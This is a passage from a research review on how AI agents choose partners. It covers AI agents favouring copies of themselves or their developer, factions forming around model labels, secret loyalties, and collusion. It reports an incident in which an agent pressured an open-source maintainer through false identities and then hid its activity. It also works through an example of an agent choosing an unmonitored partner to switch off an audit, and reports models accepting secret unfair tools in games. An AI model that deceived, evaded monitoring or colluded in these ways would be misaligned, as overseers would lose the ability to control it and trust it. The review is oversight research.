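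Cassel and colleagues ran 40 more sessions between two Opus agents and asked for summaries of Cedar's reasoning. Opus mentioned its partner's identity in half of the summaries. In about ten, it gave that identity as a reason, always for paying, and said that copies of itself weren't really competing or that it could trust the request. In a similar test with shared computing capacity, one summary described the partner as "the same model working toward the same overall goal". Opus inferred this shared goal from its partner's name, which is unreliable evidence, since GPT-5.5 benefited from the name almost as much as a real copy did when the labels were swapped. One Opus agent refused to give and wrote that appeals to a shared identity wear away the boundaries between roles.

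Cassel and colleagues say they don't know what drives the bias. A model might identify with its family, or the label might work as a sign of group membership.

They add that favouring one's own family could be reasonable if the help depends on trust, because an agent may have better grounds to trust a partner whose reasoning correlates with its own. In the value model, such a partner would have a higher p or a lower L. This argument had little bearing on the purchasing test, since Cedar could check every price in a catalogue. It is stronger when an agent has to rely on a partner's claims without being able to check them.

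However, a name is a good reason for trust only if it is hard to fake, and the researchers faked it by changing the text that Cedar read. GPT-5.5 received money in 26 per cent of sessions under its own name and in 51 per cent when it was labelled Opus. On an open market, an agent that knew this would have a reason to lie about its model when it met Opus.

### Who favours their own family

Cassel and colleagues tested five models in the purchasing department and in two other settings where one agent held something that another needed. In the first, the agents shared a computing cluster, and the researchers measured what proportion of its own jobs an agent gave up. In the second, the agents shared a pool of software-testing capacity. All the model names were true. Each cell in the table gives the rate towards the agent's own model first, then the average rate towards the other four.

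| Agent | Cluster jobs given up | Gave testing capacity | Paid for the other desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% / 18% | 75% / 26% | 45% / 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% / 22% | 100% / 94% | 0% / 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% / 17% | 90% / 85% | 15% / 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4% / 41% | 50% / 98% | 0% / 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 14% / 18% | 100% / 98% | 8% / 3% |

Only some language models favour their own family. When Cassel and colleagues averaged over all five models, pairs of the same model were not significantly more generous than mixed pairs in any of the three settings. Several models gave testing capacity to almost everyone, which may have hidden some real differences. Only Opus was more generous to its own model in all three settings, and the difference in the cluster setting may be due to chance. Across all seven settings in the study, Opus showed apparent regard for other Claude models in 48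 per cent of cases and for other families in 36 per cent. Gemini also favoured its own family, mostly when it managed a subagent or talked to a peer.

Grok appears to treat its own family worse than other models. But on the cluster, the other four models also gave Grok little, giving up about 11 per cent of their jobs for it on average. Grok agents asked for help there in only 23 per cent of sessions, compared with 86 per cent or more for the other models, and an agent that doesn't ask rarely gets anything. Not asking may not explain everything, though. When sharing testing capacity, Grok halved its giving if the recipient was another Grok, while GPT-5.5, Gemini and Kimi still gave to Grok in at least 80 per cent of sessions. A test with swapped labels could settle this, but Cassel and colleagues ran one only with Opus as the giver.

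Even for Opus, the operator's instructions could matter more than the partner's name. In the capacity test, Opus gave capacity to nearly every agent when the system prompt made it responsible for dividing capacity among them all, but to almost none when the prompt made it responsible for its own service. The partner's name made the largest difference when the prompt included little about Opus's role. So an operator who wants the database agent to treat the copy and the outside model alike may only need to describe the agent's job more fully.

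Models may also be loyal to AI systems of any family. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models they tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. According to *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), Potter and colleagues caution that this does not imply friendship and may reflect patterns in human text. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found no significant difference between how models treated an AI peer facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal, which makes a special loyalty to AI systems less likely.

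### Factions around a label

In the purchasing test, Opus could decide how to treat its partner but could not choose the partner. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) let agents choose whom to contact. They put 9 to 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families into two games. In one, the group had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, agents voted to remove one another, each time by a two-thirds majority, until few enough were left. Each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others of its choice. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

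Del Giudice and colleagues showed some groups of agents no family names, some the true names, and some shuffled names. In the shuffled groups, each agent saw a false family name for every agent, including itself. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that contacted one another and later voted alike, and scored how well these clusters matched the families. The score is about 0 if the clusters and families are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The table gives the range of scores over groups of different sizes and mixes, each with 50 runs.

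| Names the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
| None (scored by real model) | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled names (scored by name shown) | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled names (scored by real model) | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents hardly sorted themselves by model when they had no names. When given model names, they split into factions by name, even if the names were false. Colour names such as teal and coral had the same effect, so the agents didn't need to know anything about a model family's reputation to form factions.

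The factions also made the groups worse at their task. On average, groups with names took 30 per cent more rounds and produced 55 per cent more text than groups without names. They succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for groups without names.

Every agent in these games was assigned the same goal, so none had to look for partners that shared it. When agents clustered by family, it was not because each family had its own goal.

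The agents may not have been loyal to their families either. A group that has to agree on a leader when no candidate is better than another needs some way to coordinate, and the agents may have used the label as a focal point. If so, it worked badly, since it led each faction to a different choice. Del Giudice and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by having groups elect a leader whose answer to a hard science question would count for everyone, which gave the agents a better basis for their votes than a name. Factions still appeared, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 under true names, and groups with names gave fewer correct answers.

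Lee assigned partners at random instead of letting agents choose them, and measured only how agents treated those partners. Each simulation had twenty agents running on the same model, split into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, agents could compliment another agent, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, do nothing in particular, criticise it or gossip about a third. Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rose or fell with these actions. Lee ran 360 simulations with six fairly small open-weight models.

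All six models treated their own group better, though by varying amounts and only when the group names were visible. By the end, agents trusted members of their own group 0.014 to 0.100 more than they trusted others. These gaps built up from small differences in each turn, because agents saw their trust scores and returned one another's favours.

Agents showed favouritism mostly by withholding kindness from the other group. Llama agents, for example, complimented their own group about 12 percentage points more often and gave the other group correspondingly more neutral responses. Hostile acts did not become more common, so counting only the types of action would have missed the bias.

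When Lee limited how often agents could cooperate or offer alliances, the trust gap shrank in all six models, whereas theories of human group conflict predict that scarcity would widen it. But the limit also removed some of the ways agents could favour anyone, so we can infer little from this about how agents would behave when they compete for something they need.

### Choosing interfaces and judges

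Outside these simulations, coding agents make a similar choice in ordinary work when they write a program that calls an AI model, because they often decide which company's model to use. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article from May 2026, reports on Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. The idea came from a university class, where Claude Code kept making Claude the chairman in a program it had written for five companies' models to debate a question.

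In one experiment, the agents had to add an AI feature to 25 half-finished Python programs. When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's interface more than 80 per cent of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then told each agent, citing invented figures, that the rival company's interface was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic's interface in 88 per cent of runs.

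In another experiment, the agents designed 30 evaluation systems for tasks such as certifying an election or assessing a clinical trial, and had to appoint a model as judge. Codex and Claude Code both almost always appointed their own model when they could name any model. Codex did so less often when it saw a list of candidates, and it followed a recommendation to appoint another model. Claude Code appointed Claude in 92 per cent of runs even when the instructions recommended a competitor.

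Codex's choices look like a default that it gives up when it hears of something better. Such a default is weak evidence of an agent's loyalties, and even weaker evidence of its goals. Claude Code's refusal to switch looks more like favouritism, because it chose the tool that was worse according to the information it had.

Opus 4.6 behaved quite differently when the researchers called it directly, without the Claude Code program. It chose Anthropic's interface in 22 per cent of runs, and in 16 per cent when they told it that OpenAI's was better. It chose itself as judge in 7 per cent of runs where the instructions recommended a competitor. Claude Code supplies the model with a system prompt and a list of "skills", one of which covers building with Anthropic's interface. In one run, Opus wrote that the benchmark figures seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI, then gave this skill and being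 Claude as its reasons for staying with Anthropic. There may also be a practical reason, since Claude Code users presumably already have an Anthropic account.

The weights were the same in both cases, but the preference appeared or disappeared depending on the text the model was given. Claude Code's choices are therefore not evidence of a preference in Opus itself.

### Familiarity from training

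A more mundane explanation for all these preferences is that models choose what is most familiar from their training data. A model might prefer a partner whose messages resemble its own writing, or an interface that appears in thousands of the programs it was trained on.

Similarity of style can't explain the results with swapped names, because a partner keeps its own writing style under any label. Del Giudice and colleagues also measured style directly, by calculating how probable each agent's messages were according to the model that received them. Messages from the receiver's own family were more probable, by up to 0.07 in log probability per character. The researchers consider this gap small, but over 100 characters it would make a message about a thousand times as probable, so a model could plausibly detect it. Stronger evidence against style as the cause of the factions is that the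 gap was present in all conditions, including those without names, where no factions formed.

Familiarity with interfaces explains more. OpenAI's interface is probably more common in public code than Anthropic's, which would account for Codex's default and for Opus's preference for OpenAI when run without Claude Code. But it can't account for the preference for Anthropic within Claude Code, since Opus had the same training data in both cases.

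A model might also prefer its own name wherever it appears because its training text contained so much praise of that name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this by changing which model each one identified itself as. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them put one of two model names next to each. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own name with the pleasant words and the rival's with the unpleasant ones for 87 to 98 per cent of the list. When the researchers called GPT-4o directly, without the website's system prompt, this fell to 51 to 53 per cent, about chance level. Without that prompt, GPT-4o often failed to identify itself correctly, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

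Identifying GPT-4o as ChatGPT in one line of the prompt restored the preference, at 91 to 94 per cent. Identifying it as a rival almost completely reversed the preference. The change was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 99 to 56 per cent, close to neutral, when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an invented model that could not have been praised in training data.

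So a model can prefer a name it has no history with, as long as it has been told that the name is its own. This fits the factions that formed around false names and colours. It also suggests another explanation for the coding experiments. The text Opus receives in Claude Code identifies it as Claude and also lists the skill for Anthropic's interface, and either could produce the favouritism. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to give the bare model only its name, and *The Quiet Bundling* reports no such run. Similarly, Cassel and colleagues always told Opus its true name, so we don't know whether it would have favoured GPT-5.5 if it had believed it was GPT-5.5.

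Training could still be the ultimate source of this favouritism. Human writing has many examples of people favouring their own group, and a model may have learned to favour whatever group it is placed in. In that case, the model would favour any partner that the prompt identifies as part of its group, even though neither the learned habit nor the group's name is evidence of the partner's goals.

### Loyalty to the developer

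Some models also favour the company that made them, even when there is no partner to help. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned in passing that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

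Some models interpreted the question as partly about the company itself, which would justify a different answer. But Claude Opus and Gemini showed a similar pattern in a second test, where the company appeared only as a tag on a post about whether language models would lead to human-level AI. Betley and colleagues say these biases are often small. They infer the values behind the biases from behaviour, and don't claim that a model supports its developer in every context.

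In *The Quiet Bundling*, neither coding agent gave meaningfully better marks to Python code that carried its own company's name. Betley and colleagues did find favouritism when they had coding agents grade written answers that all came from one model but appeared under different names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled as GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Both agents also gave higher scores to the names of more capable models, so they used names as a sign of quality as well. It isn't clear why the two results differ, but code may be easier to judge on its merits than prose, which would give the name less influence on the score.

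Asking an agent for its reasons is not a reliable way to detect this favouritism. Cassel and colleagues studied 510 sessions in which Opus dealt with another Claude model. Opus acknowledged the influence of the partner's identity in 10 per cent of them, denied it in 3 per cent and didn't mention identity in 71 per cent. (For Opus they could read only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.) Betley and colleagues' graders mostly gave no sign in their reports that the names had affected the scores. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so an operator who relies on one would still need to check whether swapping the names changes the scores.

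## Lightly supervised models and influential people as partners

The database agent's remaining candidates are the old model whose log nobody reads and the head of operations. They appeal to it mainly because of their position in the company. That appeal doesn't depend on their goals, and it could disappear suddenly if the security team started reading the log or the head of operations resigned.

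### What an unread log is worth

Supervision of a partner can help or hurt an agent, depending on the job. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), when one agent hands work to another, monitoring checks that the partner keeps to the agreement, catches failures, allows someone to step in and builds a record that can support a reputation. An agent with legitimate work to hand over gains from all of this, but one with a plan that its overseers would block has reason to avoid monitoring, because it could expose the plan.

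Suppose that two instances of the old model are running, and staff read the log of only one. The agent wants help either with removing duplicate customer records, which its overseers would welcome, or with switching off the nightly audit, which they would stop. With made-up numbers, the value model V = p × u − L gives these results:

| Job | Partner whose log staff read | Partner whose log nobody reads |
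|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.0 |
| Switching off the audit | 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3.0 | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.0 |

The agent might want the audit gone because it slows down queries, because it would reveal an old mistake, or because an outsider has asked for customer data. Each of these different goals gives it the same reason to prefer a partner whose log nobody reads. The old model may share none of them and may help only because it helps whoever asks. So preferring such a partner can be evidence that the agent's goals conflict with the overseers' without being evidence that they match the partner's.

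Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two can be. The probabilities here are again illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the choice | Chance of choosing the unsupervised model | Probability after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict with the overseers | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Conflict, but no goal shared with the partner | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Conflict, and a goal shared with the partner | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

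An agent's choice of a lightly supervised model or an influential person as a partner raises the probability of a conflict from 10 to 27 per cent, which would justify an investigation. But if there is a conflict, the choice raises the probability that the agent also shares a goal with its partner only from 20 to 22 per cent.

### Innocent reasons to choose an unsupervised model

The most probable hypothesis in the table is still that there is no conflict, because light supervision often comes with other advantages. The old model on the test server may also:

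- refuse fewer legitimate requests, because nobody has added the company's usual content filters;
- cost less, because it is old and the company has already paid for the server;
- reply faster, because no other system checks its messages first;
- have wider permissions, as accounts on test machines sometimes do.

All of these would attract an agent with nothing to hide. A low refusal rate is the hardest to interpret, because a model that rarely objects is convenient for both legitimate and illegitimate work. But an experimenter can vary refusals and supervision separately, since a model can refuse almost nothing and still have every message logged.

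The most useful test would offer an agent two instances of one model with the same filters, price, speed and permissions. The experimenter would truthfully tell the agent that staff read only one instance's log, then give it some jobs that its overseers would approve of and some that they would stop. An agent that only wants a fast or cheap partner should have no preference, or should prefer the supervised instance in case something goes wrong. An agent that chooses the instance with the unread log only for the jobs its overseers would stop is probably avoiding them. If it chooses that instance for every job, the reason is less clear, since it might dislike monitoring in general or assume that staff don't watch that instance because they trust it.

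The overseers may see which partner the agent picks. An agent that realises this and wants to hide something might choose the supervised partner to look innocent. Finding no preference for unsupervised partners is therefore only limited reassurance.

A search found no experiments that vary how closely a candidate partner is supervised, and the nearest ones vary something else. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model passes simple sums to one of two peers that differ in accuracy, and sees how often each has been right. In one task from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a model learns whether a partner's work passed a quality check, then chooses one of several contracts for the remaining jobs or an audit alone. The model can choose supervision there to protect itself, whereas the worrying case is when supervision by someone else threatens the model's plan.

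The design Wang and colleagues used for personality would need little change, since each candidate's description could state who reads its log instead of what its personality is.

### What influential people supply

A person such as the head of operations can give an AI agent things that another agent usually can't. She can grant permissions, so that the agent gets into a system without breaking any rules. She has a budget and the legal standing to sign a contract with a supplier and answer for it in court. She also has credibility, so colleagues may act on a request from her that they would ignore from an AI agent.

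Experiments suggest that credibility could matter a good deal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that Dvorak and colleagues had 3,552 people play classic economic games against a person or a language model. People trusted and cooperated significantly less when they knew the other player was a language model. An agent that needs help from many people may therefore do better by winning over one person the others trust.

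A preference for influential people is the weakest evidence of shared goals among the preferences discussed so far, because permissions, money, legal standing and credibility help with almost any goal. Suppose an agent would turn to the head of operations with probability 0.95 if it shared her goals and 0.90 if it didn't. An observer who starts with a prior of 0.20 and sees the agent turn to her should raise the probability of a shared goal only to 0.21.

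Training further weakens the evidence. Developers train models to be helpful and to follow instructions from the people in charge, so an agent may go to the head of operations because that is the correct procedure. It may also have learned to favour high-status people even when this gains it nothing. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models assisting with peer review reproduced biases towards prestigious authors and institutions. Those models presumably had nothing to gain from the bias.

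If the agent also agrees with everything the head of operations says, this is little further evidence of shared goals. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents that made risky decisions in pairs moved towards their partner's choices about as much as people did. Agreement can therefore result from a partnership, and an observer shouldn't assume that it was the reason for the partnership. Asking the agent wouldn't help much either, because agents' reports about responsibility for the decisions were largely unrelated to how they had compromised.

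How the agent responds to a refusal is more informative. If it went to the head of operations because she has the right to decide, it should accept her refusal or object openly. If it only needed her approval to get something done, it may try to pressure her, mislead her or find someone else who will approve. Even this would mainly show whether the agent respects her authority, since an agent that accepts her refusal may still want something quite different from what she wants.

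### An agent that wanted a maintainer's approval

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Incident Report*, which describes an agent that did not accept a refusal. In AISI's tests, seven models worked on a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. One agent proposed a harmful change to a public open-source project, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. It then used false identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When others questioned the proposal, the agent disguised its earlier activity and considered continuing under a new identity.

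AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went beyond the task even when their instructions would have worked.

The agent evidently sought out the maintainer because the maintainer could approve code. It is hard to say the two had shared or even compatible goals, since maintainers generally want to keep harmful code out. The false identities also suggest that their goals differed, because an agent that expected the maintainer to want the same result could have explained the plan honestly. The two weren't a coalition either, since the maintainer never agreed to the result the agent was working towards.

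The case is limited evidence of how agents treat people. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was part of an exercise, it may have had less reason to hold back. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most of them came from a single line of activity by one agent running on Claude Mythos 5. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards for the tests. The case shows that an agent can pursue a person for their authority, but it is little evidence of how often agents do this.

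### Trust games between AI and people

People usually have more influence than AI systems, which complicates any real choice between the two. A trust game removes this problem. One player receives $10 and sends any part of it to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and may return some of it or keep it all.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, gave this game to models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several small open-weight models. Most of them sent more money to a partner described as human than to one described as a language-model agent. Vicuna-33b sent 40 cents more to a human, and 84 cents less to an agent, than it sent when the prompt didn't specify the kind of partner.

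Xie and colleagues also used a dictator game, in which the partner can't return anything, to find out how much of the sending depended on an expected return. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game. In earlier experiments, people had sent $6.00 and $3.60. So the expected return accounts for about 40 per cent of what people sent, but only about 9 per cent of what GPT-4 sent. GPT-4 would have sent most of the money anyway, either from something like regard for its partner or from a general habit of generosity.

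GPT-4 also preferred trusting another player to taking an equally good gamble. When both had a 46 per cent chance of success, it trusted the player in 72 per cent of cases and took the gamble in 21 per cent. People had a weaker preference, trusting the player in 54 per cent of cases and gambling in 29 per cent.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also had a weakness from the start, because each model played one of 53 invented people with a name, an age and a job, and may only have been predicting what that person would do, as in the experiments on choosing friends.

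Later trust games also suggest that first moves don't reliably predict lasting partnerships. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4 sent a median of 70 per cent of its money when assigned detailed human characters in a single-round game. Over repeated rounds, only Claude without an assigned character began with as much trust as people do, and the models repaid trust significantly differently from people.

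### A preference for AI-written text

The word "human" may have attracted those models, but text written by humans appears to make an option less attractive to language models. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models mostly favoured the item described by a language model. Laurito and colleagues warned that AI agents with this bias could discriminate against people in general when making economic decisions.

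The full version of the study, published in 2025, covered 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt its results from the public data. All five models chose the item with GPT-4's product description 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges did so 36 per cent of the time. The models' preference is therefore hard to explain by the quality of GPT-4's descriptions, at least as humans judge it.

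Żatuchin mainly asked whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The five models both wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so Żatuchin could compare how often each model picked its own text over the human one with how often it picked another model's.

| Type of item | Chose own text | Chose other models' text | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
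| Scientific abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Across all three types, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would very probably have shown a difference of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, showed no extra preference for each other's text.

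The models therefore seem to share a preference for AI-written text, and any preference for their own text is small by comparison. An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin also re-analysed, did find that models preferred background passages they had written themselves. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question restates the answer the model would already give, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for text that matches its answer.

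The same preference could affect an agent's choice of partner, though none of these models was choosing one. If the database agent picks a partner from written offers, an AI system may have an advantage over the head of operations. She could perhaps remove that advantage by having a language model rewrite her offer, without changing her goals.

### An AI that secretly serves one person

An agent may seek out an influential person because its goal is to serve that person. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a state, an executive or another powerful party, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) credits Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) with arguing that secret loyalties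 to institutional leaders are a key risk factor for AI-assisted coups.

Such a loyalty can amount to a shared goal in the strict sense. Suppose the head of operations wants to run the company. Her goal is about herself, but an agent that wants *her* to run the company ranks outcomes exactly as she does. Two agents that both want this also share a goal with each other, so anyone worried about coalitions would have to consider every model with the same loyalty. An agent that only carries out her instructions may not share her goal, because it may have no preference about who runs the company once the instructions stop.

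Any agent that wants something from the head of operations will look loyal to her while she is powerful. An observer could test whether it is loyal by watching how it treats her after she loses her post. It would also help to see how the agent treats her successor, and a consultant who influences the owners but has no formal authority.

| Why the agent sides with her | After she loses her post | Towards her successor | Towards the consultant |
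|---|---|---|---|
| Her influence | Drops her | Sides with the successor | Sides with the consultant |
| Deference to the post | Drops her | Sides with the successor | Shows no special regard |
| Loyalty to her | Stays with her | Helps only if this serves her | Helps only if this serves her |

If the agent stayed loyal to the head of operations after she lost her influence, that would be good evidence, especially if the agent lost something by doing so. But it might stay loyal because it expects her to return to power, so the evidence is stronger if she clearly can't. A loyal agent might also appear to drop her so that her successor will trust it and it can do more for her. And if someone had made the agent loyal to whoever holds the post, it would behave much like one that had learned ordinary deference. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to look for things the agent does for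 the head of operations and hides from everyone else.

Comparing her with other people could help even while she is in power. When Lamerton and Roger deliberately gave models a loyalty to one politician, it appeared in about 70 per cent of relevant conversations, but in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician. The other people need to be similar to her. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that a model trained to be loyal to one leader might develop a broader leaning instead. Such a model might stay with a leader who had lost power, but it would also favour similar people.

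How realistic the danger is depends partly on how capable the models are. *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, judges that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone across many situations, but may acquire them soon. The maintainer case gives some reason to think these traits may not be far off, since that agent kept up a deception without being told to, though it did so in service of its assigned task.

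According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in July 2025 people found that Grok 4, a deployed model, consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, which Musk founded, called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. Grok may have been loyal to Musk, or it may have assumed that its opinions should match those of its company's founder. If it stopped consulting Musk's views when told that another company had made it, the second explanation would be more likely.

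## Collusion between agents that do not share goals

Overseers worry about whom an agent works with mainly because the partners might act together against everyone else. Partners can do this without sharing goals. Companies that compete for the same customers have often agreed to overcharge them, and AI agents with different or even opposed goals can make similar agreements.

### Joint benefit at someone else's expense

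Collusion has no universal definition. Hammond and colleagues describe it as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of one or more others. The classic examples usually break a law, a rule or an ethical standard as well. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, use a more formal version. Let U_i be the payoff that party i can expect. A group colludes if its members change their behaviour so that

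U_i(after) > U_i(before) for every member, and U_i(after) < U_i(before) for every outsider.

Each inequality compares a party's payoff only with that party's own earlier payoff. If A's payoff rises from 5 to 7, B's rises from 5 to 6 and C's falls from 5 to 2, then A and B have colluded against C, even though each would like the other's share. Two parties can therefore collude without a common final goal, provided they both benefit.

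Agents that share a goal can also collude. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to agents whose interests fully agree, if the people in charge don't want them to cooperate. They also warn that older definitions may fit AI systems badly. It is hard to say that a simple pricing algorithm intends anything, and two systems can coordinate without exchanging messages because of a common cause, such as their training.

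An odd joint result isn't enough to establish collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Presumably nobody bought it, so neither seller gained.

### Why rival sellers keep prices high

Two companies each have an agent that sets the price of the same product every week, and each agent's only goal is its own company's profit. If both keep the price high, each earns 10 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that week and its rival earns nothing. After that, neither relies on the other to keep its price high, so both charge a low price and each earns 4 a week.

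In a single week, each agent does better by undercutting. Over many weeks, the answer depends on how much it cares about later profits. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a point next week is worth this week. Keeping the price high for good is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting now is worth

18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the high price is at least as good if 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so

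δ ≥ 8/14 ≈ 0.57.

The threat of a price war is credible because an agent gains nothing by raising its price while its rival's stays low. The relationship also doesn't have to be long. If δ is the probability that there will be another week, a value of 0.57 means the agents expect to meet only about 2.3 times in total.

The two agents remain rivals throughout. They agree only that 10 each is better than 4 each, which is enough to sustain the cartel.

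Agents that both wanted the highest total profit would behave differently from rivals if the game were short. Together they earn 20 at the high price and only 18 if one undercuts, so they would keep the price high at any discount factor, even in a single week. In a long game, rivals may also keep prices high, so an observer can't tell the two kinds of agents apart by their prices. An observer would learn more from a week that both agents know is the last, although two copies of the same agent might still keep their prices high then because each expects the other to decide as it does.

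Secrecy can also make a cartel harder to sustain. If an agent can undercut for two weeks before its rival notices, it earns 18 in each of them, and the condition for sustaining the cartel becomes δ² ≥ 8/14, or δ ≥ 0.76. Colluding agents therefore have an incentive to monitor each other, even if they hide their actions from everyone else.

Simple algorithms may already have learned to collude in real markets. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to research by Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. This result can be explained without assuming that the algorithms shared a goal.

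Language models can also collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that GPT-4 pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Apparently harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and concern about price wars helped keep them high. Anthropic's more recent price-fixing experiment suggests that newer models with a private channel can also explicitly agree with each other to fix prices.

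### Accepting a secret alliance

Agents in a market can start colluding without deciding to. Zeng and Rudzicz studied cases where an agent has to decide whether to collude. They put four language-model agents into one of two games and offered one of them a tool that would give it and a partner an unfair advantage. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and risk elimination when they lose a challenge. In Cleanup, players compete for apples but must also keep a river clean so that the apples keep growing.

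One tool was a secret message channel between the two partners, and the other was a secret strategy hint. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

The alliance needed the consent of both sides:

1. The first agent accepted or refused the tool, with no penalty for refusing.
2. If it accepted, it chose one of the other three players as a partner.
3. That player received an invitation and accepted or refused it independently.
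4. The tool began to work only if both had accepted.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools in at least 98 per cent of offers, often while acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

Most of the models agreed to form an alliance before they knew who would be in it. Liar's Bar is a purely competitive game, so a shared final goal is unlikely to be the reason. An agent that only wants to win already has a reason to want one fewer opponent who will challenge it.

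Instructions to win explain only part of this. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint in only 14 per cent of offers but still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate fell to 24 per cent for the hint and 68 per cent for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash and all the open-weight models that had accepted before kept accepting. These models may have inferred from the rules that they should try to win, or they may accept almost any tool. The second explanation is plausible because they also accepted fair tools available to everyone.

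The models' choice of partners is more surprising. When they accepted the hint, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 97 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95 per cent of the time. Picking at random among three players would have given about 33 per cent. Claude refused every invitation. The table shows how many offers led to a working alliance.

| First agent | Accepted channel | Channel alliance formed | Accepted hint | Hint alliance formed |
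|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Gemini formed nearly all the alliances it proposed because it usually invited GPT-4.1, which accepted. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 could have done as well by inviting almost anyone but Claude. They seem to have overlooked the chance that a partner would refuse, which affects p in the value model V = p × u − L.

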